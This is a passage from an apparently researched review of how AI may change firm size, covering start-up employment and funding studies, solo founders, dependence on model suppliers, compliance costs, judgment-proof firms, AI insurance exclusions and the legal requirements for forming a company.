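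But Hadfield and Koh present this as a possibility, and they also point out that developers can't be sure what an AI agent is trying to achieve and that thousands of copies may make the same mistake at once. A large firm might therefore save money on managing people only to spend more on controlling its agents.

Klein and Wieczorek (2026), in *The Headless Firm*, predict smaller units in many industries. They imagine a user telling an AI system what she wants, and the system passing the work to specialized agents from many small suppliers. The suppliers connect through a shared protocol, a technical standard for describing and exchanging work. Linking 100 suppliers directly to one another would take 4,950 connections, but linking each of them to the protocol takes only 100.

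Klein and Wieczorek think specialists will beat large firms in fast-changing fields such as law and software, because a specialist can spread the cost of keeping up to date over many clients. They expect large firms to win in manufacturing and logistics, where knowledge is more stable and AI mainly makes large organizations easier to supervise. Their prediction therefore conflicts less with Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's than it first appears to.

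The Headless Firm is still largely a hypothesis. Klein and Wieczorek haven't tested its model against data on firm sizes, and they founded a company that builds infrastructure for this kind of business. The model depends on their assumption that the cost of checking a job rises more slowly than the number of suppliers involved. They accept that this fails when suppliers' work is tightly connected, as in safety-critical control systems. A company that controls the protocol could also favour its own services, which would centralise power again.

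### Who answers for the work

Klein and Wieczorek also point out that cheaper computing doesn't remove the cost of an AI's mistakes. Suppose an AI agent handles contracts on which a mistake would cost $1 million, and it makes one in every thousand contracts. The expected loss is $1,000 per contract, even if the computing costs a few cents. Better AI would make mistakes rarer, but somebody would still have to bear the remaining losses. Klein and Wieczorek expect some mid-sized firms to survive as "trust boutiques", which let AI do the work and sell their willingness to take responsibility for it.

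In *Redrawing the AI Map*, Hydari and Muzaffar (2026) develop this idea into a theory of where firms will and won't break up. They distinguish the place where a user requests work from the place where responsibility, evidence and approval lie. AI can move the first to another company without moving the second. For example, a lawyer who gets a perfect list of precedents from an outside AI service is still responsible for the brief she files.

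In their theory, whether a firm can safely hand a task to an outside AI service depends on how much it costs to check the result and whether responsibility can pass to the supplier. Extracting figures from invoices is easy to hand over, because a clerk can compare the figures with the originals and the supplier can guarantee their accuracy. An audit opinion is much harder to hand over, because it depends on documented evidence, professional judgment and the approval of someone who must defend it later. Many businesses will therefore buy drafts and calculations from outside while keeping final decisions in-house.

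This is a plausible account of current professional rules, but Hydari and Muzaffar's cases illustrate the theory rather than test it. Hydari and Muzaffar also expect the boundaries to move. Certification, insurance and new rules could make responsibility easier to transfer, and better tools could reduce the work of checking. Automated investment advisers in the United States, for instance, operate within the existing system for registering advisers.

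Accountability also doesn't always require a large organization. A small audit practice can sign an opinion if it has the necessary licence and insurance.

### Functions that do not consist of thinking

Theorists attribute to large organizations at least seven functions that AI can't perform just by making intellectual work cheaper. Most of these functions depend more on property, time or legal status than on a large staff.

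- **Control of scarce assets.** An owner decides what to do with a factory when no contract settles the matter. Theorists disagree about whether sufficiently clever contracts could replace ownership.
- **Protection of specialized investments.** Common ownership makes it safer to spend money on something with little value elsewhere. AI may reduce the need for this where it can adapt a product to several suppliers.
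- **Authority over people.** Employees agree to follow instructions within limits. Coase thought this defined the firm, whereas Hart considers control of assets more fundamental.
- **A lasting reputation.** A firm can have a good name that is worth protecting after its founders leave. It isn't clear how far ratings and secure records could do the same for a new group.
- **A separate pool of assets.** Entity shielding lets lenders rely on a firm's property without investigating its owners. Small companies get this protection too, so it gives large ones no special advantage.
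- **Responsibility for results.** Someone must be able to defend a decision and pay for mistakes. Hydari and Muzaffar think insurance and certification could shift some of this responsibility, but less easily where the law attaches it to a particular professional.
- **Favourable legal treatment.** Taxes and other rules can make a transaction cheaper inside a firm than between firms. This advantage does grow with size, and it lasts until a government changes the rules.

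## Statistics on new firms: team size, capital and physical assets

Theories of the firm disagree about whether AI will make companies smaller. New companies are a good place to look for an answer because, as Bena, Bian and Giannetti argue in *Prompted to Start* (2026), a new technology should affect them earlier than established firms, which usually adopt it slowly. A founder who starts this year can plan the whole business around AI without having to change existing staff and routines.

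Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, more new companies have formed, and they have been somewhat smaller. But they still need capital, and the companies that AI helps most seem to raise more of it.

### Smaller teams

Gupta, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship*, followed 94,789 American start-ups, founded between 2018 and 2021, up to 2025. They used online CVs to identify each firm's jobs just before ChatGPT's release, then estimated the share of the firm's tasks that generative AI could do, which they call its exposure. Exposure would be high for a copywriting firm and low for a roofing firm. They then compared how employment changed after the release at more and less exposed firms.

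Economists call this a difference-in-differences design. A recession that cut every start-up's staff by 5% wouldn't affect the result, because the comparison uses only the gap between the two groups. But anything else that hit exposed firms harder at the same time would look like an effect of AI. To reduce this risk, Gupta and colleagues adjusted for whatever happened in each industry and each state in each quarter.

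Employment fell by about 8% at a fully exposed start-up, meaning one where AI could do every task. The paper gives the median exposure of real start-ups as 31% in one place and 40.5% in another, which implies a fall of 2.4% or 3.1% at a typical firm. These firms have 11 employees on average, so that is about a third of one job. At full exposure, employment fell by 19% if the founder had a computer science degree, but by only 3 to 5% if the founder wasn't technical.

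The difference is larger among companies founded after ChatGPT's release than among existing start-ups. Bena and colleagues find that new start-ups with above-median exposure have nearly 25% fewer employees at the end of their founding year, or roughly one person fewer, given the sample average of 4.6. The effect may be larger because a new firm can leave a job unfilled without dismissing anyone.

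In *AI-Native Firms*, Kim and Koning (2026) found that companies built around AI had 25% fewer employees than others of the same industry and age, in a sample of nearly 2,900 start-ups backed by the investor Y Combinator. The gap was 12% in a wider sample of venture-backed firms, according to HCAMag's *Will AI-native firms require fewer workers?* Valuations were comparable, so the AI companies were valued more highly per employee. Kim and Koning describe their results as correlations. People who found AI companies may differ from other founders, and investors may be paying more for any company that uses AI.

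Kim and Koning found that firms whose job advertisements mentioned AI coding tools were no smaller than other firms, after controlling for other differences, but firms that built AI into their product had about ten fewer employees than comparable firms. A tutoring company, for instance, needs far fewer staff if it sells lessons from an AI tutor than if it gives its human tutors a chatbot.

Many firms also don't know where AI would help them. *Mapping AI into Production* reports a field experiment on 515 high-growth start-ups, some of which received information about how other firms had reorganized around AI. Those that received it found 44% more uses for AI. This obstacle is probably temporary, since such knowledge spreads.

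The people AI-native startups still employ may be harder to replace. The Next Web's *AI-native startups hire fewer juniors and more elites, Harvard study finds* describes the staff in Kim and Koning's sample as disproportionately senior, educated at elite universities and based in Silicon Valley. A small group with AI may save the salaries of several juniors but still have to compete for the most expensive engineers.

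### More firms, mostly small ones

Bena and colleagues also counted new firms in American industries, which they ranked by how often users ask Anthropic's Claude to do the kinds of task those industries involve. After 2022, the number of new firms grew over 20% more in the industries above the median than in those below it. The whole increase came from firms that were small for their industry, and the number of larger entrants didn't change.

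The size of this effect is uncertain. Bena and colleagues found a difference of 3.8% when they used government data on business applications, which they could compare only across about 20 broad sectors. Gupta and colleagues found about 6% more new start-ups in highly exposed markets. All three estimates are positive, but the largest is about five times the smallest.

Cai, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI as "Co-founder"*, used the registration records of 12.8 million Chinese companies from 2021 to 2024. They divided the country into hexagons of about five square kilometres and identified the 6% where someone had filed an AI patent in the 2010s, expecting people there to adopt AI sooner. They then compared these hexagons with others in the same city, before and after ChatGPT's release. Relative to the others, the hexagons with AI patents gained about eight small firms a quarter and lost about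 three large ones. The net gain equals 6% of all firms that Chinese founders registered after the release.

"Large" here means firms with registered capital of at least 1 million yuan, or roughly $140,000, so a modest workshop could qualify. Registered capital is also a poor guide to how many people a firm employs. Chinese founders were registering companies with less capital, but their founding teams hardly shrank. The average number of executives at a new firm fell by less than 1%, and the number of shareholders by 1.4%.

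AI may not be the only cause. China dropped most of its pandemic restrictions in December 2022, a week after ChatGPT's release, and busy districts with many patents may have recovered faster than quiet ones in the same city. The largest increase was in retail, and catering and entertainment also grew, as one would expect after a reopening. Cai and colleagues partly address this by showing that districts with unusually many patents outside AI had no comparable increase. China also revised its company law in December 2023 to make shareholders pay in their registered capital within five years, which gave founders a reason to register less. Comparing hexagons within a city removes the effect of the new law only if the law affected all of them equally.

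### Do start-ups with AI need less money?

Gupta and colleagues find that start-ups more exposed to AI raised more capital after ChatGPT's release, though one might expect them to raise less if AI eased their need for it. A fully exposed start-up was 21% more likely to receive venture capital and 59% more likely to reach a late-stage round, and its total funding was about 50% higher. At the average exposure of 31%, the increase in the chance of receiving venture capital would be about a third as large. Exposed firms' contributions to GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, also rose by 64% at full exposure, and these firms became more likely to rank among the top fifth by sales.

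Capital and intellectual work may be complements, as in the weak-link models. A firm that can write more software has more to gain from money for marketing and senior staff. The funding may instead reflect investors' enthusiasm for any business that AI might transform. Gupta and colleagues checked that companies selling AI products weren't behind the fall in employment, but that doesn't show what drove the funding.

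The savings on staff are small compared with the funding start-ups need. On average, firms in the study pay about $1.5 million a year in salaries and earn about $0.7 million in sales, leaving a gap of $0.8 million before any other costs. Cutting the salary bill by 8% would save $120,000, and cutting it by 3% would save $45,000. These averages come from somewhat different sets of firms, and the data end in August 2025, before the sharpest improvement in AI agents. But even a saving several times as large would leave the average start-up dependent on its backers.

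Investors seem to be putting smaller amounts into more firms. Gupta and colleagues examined 15,830 first funding rounds and compared venture capital firms by how exposed their earlier investments had been. Among the more exposed investors, the average first round shrank by 12% and the number of investments rose by 7%, while the total invested didn't change significantly. More groups can therefore get a first investment, though a smaller one.

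Rising interest rates are hard to rule out as an explanation for all these findings, because the Federal Reserve was raising rates steeply as ChatGPT spread, and higher rates can also make start-ups cut staff. Gupta and colleagues repeated their employment analysis without firms that had already taken venture capital, which should be the most sensitive to rates, and the result held. Their comparison of investors is less secure. It adjusts for the age and size of each investor's portfolio but not for its industries, so if higher rates hit software investors hardest, part of the 12% may be due to rates rather than AI. It is harder to see why higher rates would lead the same investors to back more companies. Bena and colleagues found that recovery from the pandemic couldn't explain their results, but they didn't run a similar test for interest rates.

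### Solo founders and the funding gap

Solo founders' share of new companies rose from 23.7% in 2019 to 36.3% in the first half of 2025, according to data from Carta, which keeps ownership records for start-ups (Walker and Shad, 2025, *Solo Founders Report 2025*). Carey (2026), in *Solo founding is at an all-time high*, puts the share at 63% of the standard corporations formed through Atlas, the payments company Stripe's incorporation service, in part of the second quarter of 2026. Solo Founders (2026), a newsletter that promotes founding alone, explains that Stripe counts companies when they incorporate and Carta counts them once they start raising money. Many solo founders may never raise money. Solo founders can hire employees, so these aren't all one-person companies.

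Solo founders get a disproportionately small share of investors' money. They started 30% of the companies founded in 2024 but received 14.7% of the cash that companies on Carta raised that year in priced rounds, in which investors buy shares at an agreed valuation. Taken at face value, these figures mean that a solo founder's company received about 40% as much as a team's. But much of the money went to older companies, started when fewer founders worked alone. Using solo founders' share of the companies founded in 2019 instead raises the figure to about 55%.

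Walker (2025), in *VCs Don't Like Solo Founders but Should They*, raises the possibility that investors who avoid solo founders may be following an outdated habit. Walker reports that solo founders who get funded raise rounds in line with those of teams and perform about equally well, so the funding gap seems to arise because fewer solo founders get funded at all. But if investors were rejecting many good solo founders out of habit, one might expect the few who got funded to outperform funded teams. Equal performance is therefore evidence against the habit explanation, but only weak evidence, because we can't tell from an average how the solo founders who narrowly missed funding would have done.

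The traditional argument for a second founder, according to TechRound, is that one person lacks some of the necessary skills and that the company needs to survive a setback. AI can supply many of the skills but helps less with surviving a setback, because a company that one person runs with fifty agents may depend on her even more than one she runs with five colleagues. Walker and Shad find that solo founders also hire sooner. Half make their first hire within 399 days, compared with 480 days for teams, which suggests that solo founders still lack something a colleague provides.

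Revenue data give investors some reason to prefer teams. Among companies that incorporated through Atlas in 2022 and 2023, the top tenth of teams earned 53% more revenue than the top tenth of solo founders by their 24th month, and Carey finds that the difference remains after accounting for investors' funding. The gap was only 5% among the very best companies that took no outside money. These companies started before AI agents worked well, so later cohorts may differ.

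The gap may also reflect what solo founders choose to build. Somebody who sells a small piece of software to a few hundred customers may never need an investor. *Stripe Atlas startups in 2025* (Carey, 2025) reports that the share of new Atlas companies raising money within three months fell from 3.1% to 2.2%, and suggests that founders can now do more with less. But growth in the number of new companies could explain much of this fall. The number of new corporations in Delaware, where Atlas companies incorporate, grew by 28%, while the number of very early investments hardly changed. If 28% more companies compete for the same number of investments, a share of 3.1% falls to 2.4% even if founders want money as much as before.

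None of these figures can distinguish between the three explanations, which would require data on who asked for money and was refused. The distinction matters to a small group because investors can drop a habit within a few years, but the risk of relying on one person lasts as long as that person is hard to replace.

### Industries that need machines and buildings

If a lack of capital holds back new firms, this should be most visible where a business needs expensive equipment before it can sell anything. At first sight, the Chinese data fit this. Cai and colleagues find that the number of new firms rose most in retail, business services and technology services, while it was flat or fell in construction and manufacturing. The effects were also strongest among firms that needed less financing.

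But AI can do less of the work in construction than in marketing, so it would probably lead to fewer new firms in construction than in marketing even if equipment were free. Builders and manufacturers may also face higher compliance costs. A better test would use an industry where AI can do much of the intellectual work but equipment is still expensive.

Cai and colleagues scored each firm by how far its business involved supplying the foundations of AI, such as models, chips, cloud computing and data centres. Hexagons with AI patents gained 0.8 AI suppliers a quarter, compared with 4.2 other firms, a gap Cai and colleagues attribute to the capital and expertise that AI suppliers need. But AI suppliers make up only about 20% of all new companies and account for 17% of the increase, so they grew almost as fast as other firms relative to their numbers. The scores come from a language model's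 analysis of business descriptions, so some of these suppliers may own no expensive equipment.

Founders also give up some control when they raise capital. Carta's *Founder Ownership Report 2026* (2026) shows that the typical founding team owns about 56% of its company after a seed round, which is usually the first substantial investment, and 36% after the next round, Series A. After Series A, founders in digital industries own 37.5% and founders in physical industries own 30.5%. By Series C, two rounds later, the typical team owns 16.1%.

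A group that buys machines with other people's money can therefore end up with less say over them, which is a loss of power in Hart's theory. Solo founders keep more ownership. According to Walker, they own 28% of their companies when they sell them or take them public, while the lead founder of a team owns 16%. Ownership shares aren't the same as votes, and some founders negotiate more control than their stake alone would give them, but those who need the most money are usually least able to do so.

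Capital is hardly a bottleneck for a rich group. For everyone else, it is likely to remain one through several generations of AI models, because a better model makes a factory cheaper to plan but doesn't provide the money to build it.

### Access to the strongest models

Bena and colleagues classified start-ups whose products depend on generative AI and found that nearly 95% relied on outside models to a high or moderate degree. Only 1.3% built their own core models, computing infrastructure or data layers. A start-up that relies on an outside model has a contract for access, but its supplier can raise the price, change the terms or stop selling the model.

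Suppliers may also decide not to sell their best models. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. During such a pause, small firms keep the models they already use, but a laboratory can have better AI than any outside group can buy at any price.

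The firm studies can't measure the effect of such restrictions, because they compare the years before and after a public release and their data end between 2024 and August 2025. If laboratories begin to keep their strongest models for themselves, estimates of ChatGPT's effect on small firms could be a poor guide to the effect of later models.

Competition between AI suppliers limits a firm's dependence on any one of them. When Bena and colleagues looked for public evidence of which AI tools start-ups used internally, OpenAI's products accounted for 49% of the mentions and Anthropic's for 22%. A firm that loses one supplier can therefore often turn to another. Cai and colleagues note that most of the early Chinese models were open-source or open-weight, so anyone could download and run them. A supplier can't withdraw a model that a firm has already downloaded, but the firm must pay for the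 hardware to run it and accept that closed models may be more capable.

Even a group with full access may be unable to afford much use. Some researchers spend $23,000 a day on coding agents. At that rate, the $3.1 million that the average start-up in Gupta and colleagues' sample has raised would last one researcher about 135 days. Ordinary work costs far less. The upper estimate for Claude Fable 5.2 is $360 per acceptable freelance project, so one average start-up salary of $120,000 would pay for more than 300 projects. Computing costs are therefore a minor obstacle to running a small business but a serious one to competing with a laboratory at research.

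### More small firms without more power

Cai and colleagues call generative AI a "pro-competitive force" because it increases the number of small entrants, but registrations don't measure how much the entrants sell or whether they take customers from anyone. A town could gain a hundred one-person web shops in a year while its largest supermarket increased its share of sales, and counts of new firms would show only the web shops.

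Data on success are less encouraging for the smallest groups. Kim, Kang and Song (2026), in *Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top*, examined 160,143 launches on Product Hunt, a website for presenting new digital products. By 2025, launches by one person had grown nearly 90% more than launches by teams. Many of the additional solo products never received an update, and teams' share of the highest-ranked products increased. The ranking depends partly on users' votes, so teams may benefit from having more friends to vote for them, but there is no obvious reason that advantage would have grown after ChatGPT's release.

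Stripe's figures also show a widening gap between top and median solo founders. Four years ago, the top tenth earned about 34 times as much in their first six months as the median solo founder. In 2025 they earned 61 times as much. The median solo founder's revenue fell by 23% that year, according to Carey, although Stripe's earlier review reported a 39% rise in the median for all Atlas companies. Stripe doesn't reconcile the two figures, and because solo founders make up so much of the total, neither is safe to rely on alone.

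Evidence on market concentration is mixed. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) tracks relationships between organizations that supply and use AI from December 2022 to June 2026. By one measure, AI models are about as concentrated as a market with 28 equal suppliers. This equivalent number has tended to rise across the supply chain, which means concentration has tended to fall. But the share of relationships held by the best-connected tenth of suppliers has also tended to rise. Both can happen if new suppliers enter with few relationships while the best-connected suppliers gain share. According to the paper, concentration would probably be higher if measured by revenue instead of relationships.

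Leading firms are also attracting a growing share of the AI specialists who change jobs, according to *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026). This is a problem for small groups if a lean company depends on a few exceptional engineers, as Kim and Koning's data suggest.

Concentration doesn't prove market power either. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on bottlenecks in the AI supply chain, points out that an efficient firm can win a large share of a competitive market. It also notes that between 1990 and 2014 American markets became more concentrated nationally but less concentrated locally. It recommends examining each layer of the supply chain separately, from chips and electricity to data. The market for AI applications could contain thousands of small competitors that all buy from a handful of model developers. Each new start-up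 would then increase both the number of small firms and the number of businesses a developer could harm by changing its terms.

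## Measurements of compliance cost and liability by size of firm

A start-up with investors and a good AI supplier still has to comply with its industry's regulations, and the cost may depend little on how much it sells. Suppose a regulator requires every firm in an industry to pay for an outside audit that costs $500,000. That is 25% of annual revenue for a firm with $2 million in sales, and 0.025% for a firm with $2 billion. Economists call this a fixed cost because it doesn't change with sales.

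If every rule worked like this, compliance would weigh most heavily on the smallest firms. American data show something more complicated.

### The burden peaks at middle-sized firms

Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023) estimated the share of wages that American employers spend on complying with regulations in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*. They scored 19,636 job tasks by how closely each relates to regulation, then combined the scores with government data on jobs and pay at about 1.2 million workplaces between 2002 and 2014. A workplace with many compliance officers or environmental technicians gets a high score. To check the method, they looked at industries whose rules had changed. For example, credit card issuers' scores rose sharply after Congress restricted card fees in 2009, while similar lenders' scores stayed flat.

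The average firm spent between 1.34% and 3.33% of its wage bill on compliance, depending on how broadly one defines compliance. The share rose with firm size up to about 500 employees and then fell. Firms of about 500 employees spent a share 47% larger than the smallest firms did and 18% larger than the largest did. The largest firms therefore spent a share about 25% larger than the smallest, which is the opposite of what the audit example suggests.

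Trebbi and colleagues find evidence for two reasons that compliance costs vary with firm size. Lawmakers exempt small firms from many rules, so a firm's duties accumulate as it grows. Very large firms save money by giving compliance work to specialists. Gentler enforcement doesn't seem to explain the lighter burden on small firms.

AI could make these exemptions more valuable. If a rule applies only to firms with more than 50 employees, a firm with ten people and several hundred AI agents is exempt while doing the work of a much larger company. Lawmakers could end this advantage by basing the threshold on revenue instead of staff.

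The figures probably understate the burden on new firms. Trebbi and colleagues don't separately measure set-up costs, such as learning the rules and building systems to follow them. Their scores also depend on job titles, so if the founder of a five-person firm does the compliance paperwork herself, the data list her only as a manager and miss that work. The researchers partly address this with 14 million job advertisements, in which middle-sized firms ask for more compliance skills than small firms do for the same occupation. But founders don't advertise their own jobs, and the data exclude firms that never opened because of the rules.

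For firms that do open, the running cost of compliance looks modest. The average start-up in Gupta and colleagues' study pays $1.5 million a year in salaries, and at the national rates it would spend $20,000 to $50,000 of that on it.

### Data protection and new entrants

Evidence on entry comes from the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018. Among other things, it requires app developers to let customers see, correct and erase their personal data. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, studied 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They conclude that the law caused about a third of available apps to leave the store, and that new app entry fell by half in the following quarters.

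NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*, a summary of the study, reports that entry of new apps fell by 47% and that the number of new apps that became successful fell by more than 40%. This suggests that the missing apps would have succeeded nearly as often as new apps usually did, and so weren't all trivial. However, these figures count apps rather than firms, and large developers can withdraw apps too, so they don't show how the effect varied by size of firm.

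The law also affected which technology vendors websites used. *Privacy and Market Concentration*, by Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, tracked the vendors that more than 27,000 leading websites used for tasks such as advertising. Websites' use of these vendors for EU residents fell by 15% in the week after enforcement began. Websites were more likely to keep the biggest vendors, so concentration in the vendor market rose by 17%. Website owners might prefer a well-known vendor if they fear being blamed for the vendor's mistakes. The overall changes had faded by the end of 2018, but they persisted in advertising, the category that regulators examined most closely.

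*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a research review, regards the total costs of the GDPR as modest. It cites one estimate that technology firms' profits fell by 2.1%, and another that production costs rose by 0.1% to 0.6%. It treats the heavier burden on small firms as the more robust finding. Costs that are modest for existing firms can still greatly reduce the number of new firms entering the market if much of the expense comes before the first sale.

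### Paperwork and everything else

AI can fill in forms, keep a firm's records, track rule changes and, if the product is software, do some of the testing. But besides a person to sign the forms, a firm may need things AI can't provide by itself, such as a clinical trial, the money a bank must hold in reserve, or an independent auditor.

Suppose $300,000 of the $500,000 audit goes to preparing documents and $200,000 to the auditor for tests and an opinion. If AI cuts the cost of preparation by 90%, the total falls to $230,000, or 11.5% of the small firm's revenue. That saving might decide whether the small firm survives, but it is only about 0.01% of the large firm's revenue. However good AI becomes at preparing documents, the small firm will still pay at least 10% of its revenue for the audit.

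Labour's share of compliance costs varies by industry. Trebbi and colleagues cite industry surveys in which it was 93.9% in American finance and 68.4% in manufacturing. If AI did all of this labour for free, compliance costs would fall to about 6% of their former level in finance and 32% in manufacturing. Actual savings will be smaller, because the labour includes people who take water samples or sign for the results. The surveys date from 2006 and 2014, so they don't measure what AI has saved.

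Cheap paperwork might also lead regulators to ask for more tests and inspections. An impeccable risk assessment is weaker evidence that a firm works carefully if any firm can produce one overnight. This is speculative, but it would move costs towards work that AI can't do.

The European Union has recently tried to reduce the burden of its AI Act, which places its strictest duties on AI systems it classes as high-risk. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists the relief that smaller firms can now get:

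- simpler templates for technical documents, which the bodies that certify AI systems must accept
- lighter expectations for quality management
- priority access to schemes for testing products under a regulator's supervision
- special caps on fines.

Some of this relief used to be limited to small and medium-sized firms. It now extends to firms with fewer than 750 employees and less than €150 million in turnover, according to *What European Startups and SMEs Should Know* (2026) by ACT, a trade group that had lobbied for lighter rules. The turnover limit would exclude a firm with ten people and very large sales. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, reports that the European Commission wanted to smooth the transition for companies that outgrow the small-firm category, which makes sense if the burden peaks at middle-sized firms.

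Much of the relief applies to documentation, which AI makes cheaper anyway. The duties themselves remain, including risk management and the formal assessment of whether a system meets the rules (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). The amendment also postpones the duties for high-risk systems (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), so it is too early to observe what they will cost a small firm.

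### Firms too poor to pay for harm

A firm that follows every rule can still hurt someone. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses what happens when the party responsible is judgment-proof, meaning it can't pay the full damages.

Suppose an accident would cause $10 million of harm, and a $50,000 safety test would cut its probability from 2% to 1%. The test is worth doing because it prevents $100,000 of expected harm, and a firm that could pay the full damages would run it. But a firm with $1 million in assets can't lose more than $1 million, so the test saves it only $10,000 on average, and it will skip the test if it considers only its own money.

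More generally, such a firm takes a precaution only if

c < (p₁ − p₂) × min(A, H)

where c is the cost of the precaution, p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of an accident without and with it, A is the firm's assets and H is the harm. In this example, the test pays for itself only if the firm has more than $5 million.

Customers have two reasons to avoid a judgment-proof supplier: it can't compensate them, and it has less reason to be careful. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a report from a Washington think tank, business customers routinely refuse suppliers who can't prove they are insured. The report gives the example of oil tankers, which must carry liability insurance to enter nearly all major oil ports. In 2012 the United States and its European allies used sanctions to cut off that insurance for shipments of Iranian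 crude, and most of the world's tankers stopped carrying the oil.

Regulators may require insurance or a minimum level of assets for similar reasons. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, finds that such requirements can make firms more careful but may also exclude some poor firms that ought to operate. Compulsory insurance improves care if the insurer can observe how careful the firm is, and otherwise weakens it. Kim and Koh, in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, show that when care reduces the size of the harm instead of its probability, it can be best to ban judgment-proof parties from the activity. These results are theoretical, so they explain why a regulator might exclude small firms but don't show how often exclusion does more good than harm.

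### How insurers have treated AI since 2025

A small firm can usually solve this problem by buying insurance, but insurance for work that involves AI is becoming less certain. Most American business policies used to have no terms about AI, and insurers generally treated losses from AI like any others. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) explains that insurers are reconsidering because they have few past losses from which to calculate a price, and because a single AI error can repeat many times. A badly adjusted vision system on a production line, for example, could pass thousands of defective units before anyone noticed.

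In July 2025 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy language for American insurers, published forms that exclude generative AI. The broadest form removes coverage for injury and property damage "arising out of" the technology. In *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, Rosanes (2026) warns that a builder who used AI for one cost estimate could lose coverage for a later claim on that project. The insurer W. R. Berkley proposed an exclusion for "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a plaintiff's accusation might be enough to remove coverage.

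Trades Coverage, a company that sells insurance, counted 4,078 state filings for AI exclusions by the end of July 2026, of which 2,369 were in force. About 97% concerned types of policy that contractors and small businesses commonly carry. A filing only gives an insurer the option of using an exclusion, and AIG has said it has no current plans to use its own. In Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), the insurance lawyer Alana McMullin expects insurers to adopt exclusions quickly, but thinks some will hold back because a policy that excludes AI is harder to sell.

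Some insurers now offer specialist AI cover, with limits of up to $25–50 million per customer, according to CSIS. Those limits are very low for a multinational but ample for most small groups, whose main difficulty is qualifying for cover. Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* reports that one specialist, Armilla, requires continuing assessments of a customer's models, and another, Testudo, aims at middle-sized and large companies. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 AI risks with 26 insurance products and exclusions, including AI cover for small businesses launched in March 2026. The study records what insurers advertise, which may be more than they would pay for.

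Large firms can cover some liabilities themselves. Microsoft, Meta and Google have insured some of their technology risks through subsidiaries they own, and Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement out of its own funds. A claim one-thousandth that size, $1.5 million, would take about half of the $3.1 million that the average start-up in Gupta and colleagues' study has raised.

A small firm also cannot easily pass the cost of an AI error back to the developer. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability to a customer at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. A firm that spends $5,000 a year on OpenAI's models and loses $1 million because of a model's mistake could therefore recover at most $5,000. The main exception is for intellectual property claims, against which the large developers protect their customers.

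In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) think insurers could offer a single business billions of dollars of AI cover by 2030 if they cooperate on standards and data. They propose testing AI systems directly instead of waiting for years of claims, which could particularly help new firms because they have no claims history. *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, in Insurance Business, notes that the lead author's company has a commercial interest in specialist AI cover. CSIS is less optimistic about the timing, noting that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature.

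The lack of insurance for ordinary AI mistakes is therefore probably a temporary bottleneck. Losses that hit many firms at once are harder to insure. Trout and colleagues report that three developers supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so a fault in one model could produce thousands of claims at the same time. A small firm can't remove this risk by being careful, because it comes from a model that many other firms also use.

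### When it helps to have little to lose

Being judgment-proof can also be an advantage. Suppose a new service would earn $300,000 but has a 5% chance of causing $10 million in damages. A large firm would lose $200,000 on average, so it would decline. A firm with only $1 million in assets would pay an average of $50,000 in damages, so it would gain $250,000 on average. AI may make this strategy more common, because a small group can start such a company cheaply and start another if the first goes bankrupt.

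The strategy works best when the group sells to many people who each have little at stake and don't check whether it is insured, as with a cheap consumer app. The strategy also works better when the harm appears late or is hard to trace. Injured people and their lawyers have little reason to sue a company that can't pay, so a small group might establish itself in a market while larger competitors are still waiting for their lawyers' approval.

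Being judgment-proof, or having too few assets to pay a court judgment, works badly when one customer could lose a great deal and can check the supplier's finances. A hospital buying software to calculate drug doses will want a supplier who can pay if the doses are wrong. In trades where a licence requires insurance or minimum assets, a judgment-proof group can't legally start. Having no money also doesn't protect anyone from prosecution or a court order to stop.

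The advantage also shrinks as the group succeeds. Once the firm in the safety-test example has more than $5 million, it has enough to lose to make the test worth paying for. A group that wants lasting economic power, for example by running a payment system or supplying a city's hospitals, must persuade others to depend on it, and they will ask who will pay if it fails. If the group can't set aside enough money itself, it needs an insurer or a wealthy partner, and either may demand some control in return.

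## Statutes and court rulings: who may own, sign, bank and hold a licence

A group has to exist in law before it can buy insurance or accept a partner's money. Suppose a pharmacist and two programmers have built an AI system that renews prescriptions. To sell the service, they need a company that can own the system and sign contracts, at least one identified human behind it, a bank account, and permission from the medical regulator where their patients live. AI can fill in all the applications, but some of the offices that receive them are free to reject them.

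Statutes and court rulings are the best evidence of what each office may demand, but poor evidence of how often officials enforce a rule or how many people get round it.

### Forming a company

A legal person is a human being or organization that the law allows to own property, sign contracts, sue and be sued. The pharmacist and the programmers are already legal persons, and they can create another one for very little money. German founders can set up one kind of limited company with no fixed minimum share capital, according to *Private Limited Company*, a guide from Frankfurt's chamber of commerce (IHK). An American limited liability company (LLC) exists once someone files the right papers with a state. Registrars mostly check that the papers are complete and don't ask whether three people are enough to run the business.

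The Institute for Autonomous Companies' *Legal Personhood for Autonomous Entities* points out that somebody must still sign an LLC's formation papers and that the company needs a registered agent, who accepts legal documents on its behalf. British law requires every company to have at least one human director. A group of three people can easily meet these requirements, but they would be an obstacle for software with nobody behind it. Lawyers disagree about whether American company law already allows such software to run a company.

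### Bayern's company without members

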